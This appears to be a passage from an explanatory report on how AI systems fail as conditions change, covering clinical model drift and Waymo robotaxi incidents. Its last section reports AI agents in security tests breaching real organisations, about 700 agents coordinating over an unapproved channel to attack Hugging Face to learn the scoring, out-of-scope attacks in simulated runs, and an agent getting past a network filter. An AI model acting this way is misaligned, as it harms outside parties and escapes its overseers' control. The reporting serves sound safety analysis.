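The 91% figure counts the combinations of model and dataset that got worse, whether by a little or a lot. It doesn't mean that "91% of AI models fail over time", as people sometimes repeat. The 128 results are also far from independent, because four models share each dataset and tend to get worse with the same changes in it. The dozen or so combinations that held up could all have come from three stable datasets. The datasets also weren't a random sample of the systems that organisations use, most of which can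 be updated.

The study supports the conclusion that a model left unchanged will usually get worse eventually, in medicine and in many other fields. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, so good performance in a model's first year is weak evidence of how it will perform in its third.

### Recalibrating, retraining and withdrawing a model

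When a model's performance falls, the first thing to check is its data. If laboratory results have started to arrive late, repairing the connection may restore performance without changing the model. Adjusting the model to compensate for the delay could cause new errors once someone fixes it.

If the data are sound but the predicted risks are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. The team fits the line from the formula above to recent cases and passes each new prediction through it, so system A's 80% would become 65%. This takes far fewer cases than training a model because only two numbers need to be estimated. Recalibration might suit an example from *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, in which a model trained before vaccination to predict deaths from COVID-19 would greatly overestimate the risk afterwards. If vaccination lowered everyone's odds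 of dying by the same factor, changing the intercept would correct every prediction.

Recalibration can't improve AUROC, because adjusting the scores along a line with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the patients. It would fix most of what went wrong with system C, whose AUROC fell by only 0.02, but not with system D, whose AUROC fell by 0.07. To recover a loss as large as D's, the team has to restore missing inputs or retrain the model.

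Retraining has its own risks. In Toronto, training the model for longer at each update made it overfit to recent cases and perform worse on older ones. Adding more data from community hospitals steadily lowered performance at the academic hospitals. A hospital should therefore test a retrained model against the old one on recent cases that neither was trained on, and keep the old one available. Subasri and colleagues add that regulators have not clearly defined which parts of an authorised system a hospital may change.

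Sometimes the safest choice is to switch a model off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital stopped using the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the hospital's patient population and the model began raising spurious alerts. There was no time to collect enough outcomes for retraining, and staff could still look for sepsis as they had before. Withdrawal is harder to justify if a hospital has come to depend on the model, for instance by cutting the staff who used to do the same work. The decision should take into account the care patients would get without the model, which may be worse than the care they get with a mediocre one.

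All of this depends on someone monitoring the systems. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States. Nearly all knew that models decline, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them. Those who could describe a particular failure had mostly heard of it by chance. One recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and it was recruited partly through personal contacts. But it included people at large academic centres, where monitoring is probably better than average.

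### When a model changes its own evidence

A clinical model can appear to get worse because doctors act on its alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of the 30 cases. Only 15 patients then deteriorate, so the share of alerts that appear correct falls from 30% to 15%, even though the model ranks patients as well as before.

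A model retrained on those records would learn that such patients have a 15% risk, which is true only if they get the early treatment. It might then stop flagging some of them, in which case doctors would treat fewer of them early and more would deteriorate.

This may have affected the four-system study. Systems A and B, which prompted staff to act, ended with the lowest calibration slopes (0.71 and 0.69), while C and D, which only made their estimates available, ended at 0.85 and 0.89. If staff prevented some of the outcomes that A and B predicted, mainly among the patients with the highest scores, the predictions would look too extreme even if the models hadn't deteriorated. System A's overall rate of intensive-care transfers stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which suggests that any such effect was limited, but two systems of each kind are too few to establish whether there was one. Kopanitsa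 acknowledges this kind of feedback but did not model it.

One way around the problem is to run a model silently, so that it makes predictions on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees them and the predictions can't affect the outcomes. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend this as a stage before full use, and point out that it can't show whether the model improves decisions or patients' health. The silent stage also ends when the model goes live, which is when the feedback starts. After that, a hospital could keep withholding the predictions for a small random share of patients, which would give it data unaffected by the predictions. This is easy to defend while nobody has shown that the model helps, but once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives, the hospital would be withholding useful warnings from some patients to keep collecting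 that data.

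## Incident reports on driverless taxis and software agents

A hospital that follows a model for two years has records of the cases the model handled well and the cases it didn't. For many other AI systems, outsiders learn about failures mainly from incident reports, such as recall filings, crash reports and passengers' videos. These can show that a failure happens in real use, which the simulated robot tests could not, and a detailed report may explain how it happened. But they can't show how often it happens, because nobody files a report when a car avoids a closed lane.

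Even the number of incidents depends on how people group them. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of such reports, has a single record for 13 occasions when driverless taxis entered freeway roadworks.

The driverless taxis in these reports belong to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo carries passengers in more than ten American cities. In 2025 and 2026, its cars had trouble with several unusual conditions on otherwise ordinary roads.

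| Place and date | What stayed familiar | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | City junctions | A power cut turned off many traffic lights at once |
| San Antonio, April 2026 | A road with a 40 mph limit | Deep water covered it |
| Phoenix, April 2026 | Freeway ramps | Signs closed them for planned roadworks |
| A junction, May 2026 | Crossing traffic | Police officers directed it by hand |
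| San Francisco Bay Area, May and November 2026 | Freeway lanes | Cones closed them |
| Atlanta, May, and San Francisco, November 2026 | City streets | Heavy rain flooded them |

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road. According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept the car into a creek, as AccuWeather reported in *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), but nobody was hurt.

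The car had detected the unusual condition but responded to it wrongly, so a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have been enough to prevent this. In its letter about the recall, NHTSA (2026) describes software that may let a car "slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways".

Waymo decided on the recall four days after the event. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, but Waymo owns all the cars and can change them remotely, so none had to visit a garage. As an interim remedy, Waymo had already used weather-related controls and map changes to stop the cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The filing doesn't describe any change in what a car does when it meets deep water, though some news reports called the remedy a software update. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed.

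A month after the San Antonio failure, these restrictions failed to keep cars out of floodwater in Atlanta. One car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. Another took a reporter from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution through flooded roads several times on 20 May before leaving her stranded. Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta and five other southern cities. The recall concerned faster roads, so the Atlanta failures may have had a different cause from the one in San Antonio, but they show that limits based on weather and maps can miss a flood.

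On 18 November, central San Francisco had more rain than on any other 18 November since 1918. Waymo said it had followed the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road. But at least five of its driverless taxis got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor, whom Infobae cites in *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stood in a flooded junction for half an hour before remote operators moved it to the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day.

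Stopping is usually safer for a passenger than driving into deep water, but some of these cars blocked traffic. The reports don't establish how many of the cars stopped as a precaution and how many were disabled by the water, so it is unclear whether Waymo's earlier changes had made them more cautious.

Five days later, Waymo paused its service again, this time at 4 a.m., before the worst of the forecast weather. The company said it wanted to keep routes clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

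### Closed freeway lanes

Another recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists the 13 entries into freeway roadworks. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

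The filing gives two possible causes for such entries. The car may not have recognised the roadworks, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, a car could detect the cones correctly and still cross them. The filing doesn't specify how many of the 13 entries had each cause, or how much practice the software had had with roadworks. It is therefore reasonable, but still a guess, to think the cars failed because such scenes were rare in their training.

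Waymo stopped driving on freeways after the May entries. From 16 June it installed software that was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car if it might be in a work zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times.

On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closures. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, as Infobae reported in *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the latest incidents had followed both an earlier restriction and corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis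 from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country and recalled its whole driverless fleet, which Rivers (2026) puts at 4,488 vehicles in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall.

The department also cited a car that tried to get past the highway patrol during a "traffic break". Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that during a traffic break a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, so that nobody can overtake. He had never seen one before he moved to California. It confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind. One driver's memory is weak evidence about people in general, but it describes a good response to an unfamiliar situation.

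### Dark traffic lights and hand signals

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers. Some Waymo cars put on their hazard lights at dark traffic signals and didn't cross, and others stopped in the middle of junctions (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). The mayor asked the company to take its cars off the streets.

Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The outage produced so many requests at once that they backed up, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

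On this account, the cars could handle a dark signal, and the weak point was the human support they shared. Tests of one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed this. The figure of 7,000 is also useful because incident reports rarely include cases that went well. However, Waymo chose to publish it, and it doesn't show how many crossings involved a long delay.

The second November recall concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes from the filing. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a federal crash report that may describe the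 same event. It records an 8 mph collision in Austin in May, with no reported injuries, at a junction where police were directing traffic. Waymo finished updating the cars' software on 6 November.

An older recall shows a similar pattern. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or folded away its stop sign. In both cases the car recognised the special situation and began to respond correctly, but returned to normal driving too soon. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would have missed the fault.

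### Crash rates over 170 million miles

According to Waymo's data from 170 million driverless miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. If that means one thirteenth of the human crash rate, it is a reduction of about 92%. By November 2025, the company had claimed the same reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians and a 91% reduction in crashes that cause serious injury, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

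These are the company's own figures. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* mentions a published study that found much lower crash rates than for human drivers over tens of millions of miles, but describes it as company-backed. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in the previous year as it put more cars on the road. That analysis is an outside check on the trend, but not on the comparison with human drivers, which also needs an estimate of how often people crash on the same kinds of street, including minor crashes that they never report.

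Even if the company's figures are right, a good average can hide failures in rare conditions, as it did with the classifier that did badly on waterbirds on land. In an invented example, a driverless car has 1 crash per million miles on ordinary roads and 100 per million miles in a rare condition that makes up one mile in 10,000. Human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles on ordinary roads and 10 in the rare condition.

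| | Ordinary miles | Rare condition | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, crashes per million miles | 1 | 100 | 1.01 |
| Human driver, crashes per million miles | 5 | 10 | 5.00 |

The driverless car is about five times safer than human drivers overall but ten times more dangerous in the rare condition. Over 170 million miles, it would have about 172 crashes, fewer than two of them in the rare condition. Replacing all human drivers with this car would prevent many injuries, but sending it out in the rare condition would be a mistake.

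Crash rates also leave out failures that end without a crash. According to Waymo, none of the 11 freeway entries in October and November caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have raised the crash rate. They are also weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, all 11 would still pass without one about 5% of the time. The true risk may be far lower, but these incidents alone can't show that.

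The average crash rate describes the cars operating under Waymo's restrictions. When the company suspends service before a storm, its cars don't drive on the flooded roads, so the average includes no crashes there. This protects passengers, but it makes the crash rate a poor guide to how the software would perform if Waymo lifted those restrictions.

### Security exercises that reached real systems

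Software agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little or no human help. Developers run security exercises to test whether agents can break into computer systems, and they intend these exercises to stay inside an isolated test environment. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to explain why their agents had reached real systems.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026), the tests were misconfigured, so the models could reach systems outside the exercise. Harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The models were doing the kind of task the testers had intended, but on the wrong targets. The counts of organisations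 and systems measure the damage but don't show what share of test runs went wrong, since a single run could affect several systems.

The other case began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

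The 700 agents were 58% of the group of 1,200, but that percentage isn't a failure rate in the usual sense. Agents that exchange messages influence one another, so their actions are closer to one large incident than to 700 separate ones. Another group of 1,200 might have left Hugging Face alone, or almost all of its agents might have joined in.

METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. This makes the case harder to describe as a distribution shift. In Anthropic's tests, a set-up mistake let models doing a security task reach real systems, but in METR's account the agents were also seeking something their task had not asked them to find. A model may also behave differently if it mistakes a real system for part of a test, since awareness of being tested changed how models behaved in the experiments on covert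 actions.

Incident reports can't show how often a system fails, but simulated tests can. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's model through complete simulations of security tasks, with no real systems involved and OpenAI's protective filters switched off. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

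The institute counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, so these are real rates, and they show that the problem can occur without a faulty network connection. They apply to one kind of simulated task without the filters, so they can't be used to estimate how often the public version would go outside its permitted scope.

### Restricting, patching and pausing

The quickest response to a failure is often to restrict the conditions in which a system operates. Waymo did this on the day of the San Antonio flood, before a permanent fix existed. A restriction can work even if nobody yet understands why the system failed, but the operator has to know where the dangerous condition is. A ban on all freeways is easy to apply because the car's map shows which roads are freeways. Keeping cars away from flooded roads and closed lanes is much harder because it depends on forecasts, alerts and closure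 notices, any of which can be late or wrong.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, doubts that operators can track every hazard as it arises. After the June recall, his *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* listed three problems (school buses, floods and roadworks) for which Waymo had made a quick fix, kept operating and then had further incidents. The three freeway entries on 9 November, after another restriction, fit his argument. But the evidence is one-sided, because a restriction that keeps a car out of a flood leaves no incident to report. Restrictions could therefore be preventing most such incidents without appearing in the news.

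A patch changes how the system responds, so it can help even when nobody knew where the hazard would be, but it takes longer. Waymo began installing its roadworks software 29 days after the May entries in the Bay Area, and its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The school-bus patch may have failed too. NHTSA is investigating whether an update from late 2025 was adequate, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

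A patch is hard to verify when the conditions it addresses are rare. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closed lanes, and no entries, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. Engineers can simulate thousands of closures quickly, but only the kinds they have thought to include.

Pausing a service prevents more failures of the same kind while the pause lasts, if it starts early enough. On 18 November, cars were already stuck when Waymo suspended its service, but on 23 November it took them off the streets before the expected flooding. A pause leaves passengers without a ride and doesn't fix the underlying problem. It also stops the company from gaining experience with the difficult condition, which may be why Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

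The AI developers relied heavily on pausing work. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026).

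Cutting a test environment off from the internet also restricts operating conditions, and in principle this restriction has a much clearer boundary than a flooded road does. Testers can try to reach an outside system themselves before they give a model the exercise, and again whenever the set-up changes. This check would catch a connection left open by mistake, but it would protect less well against an agent that looks for a way out, so someone also needs to watch the network traffic and be able to stop the run.
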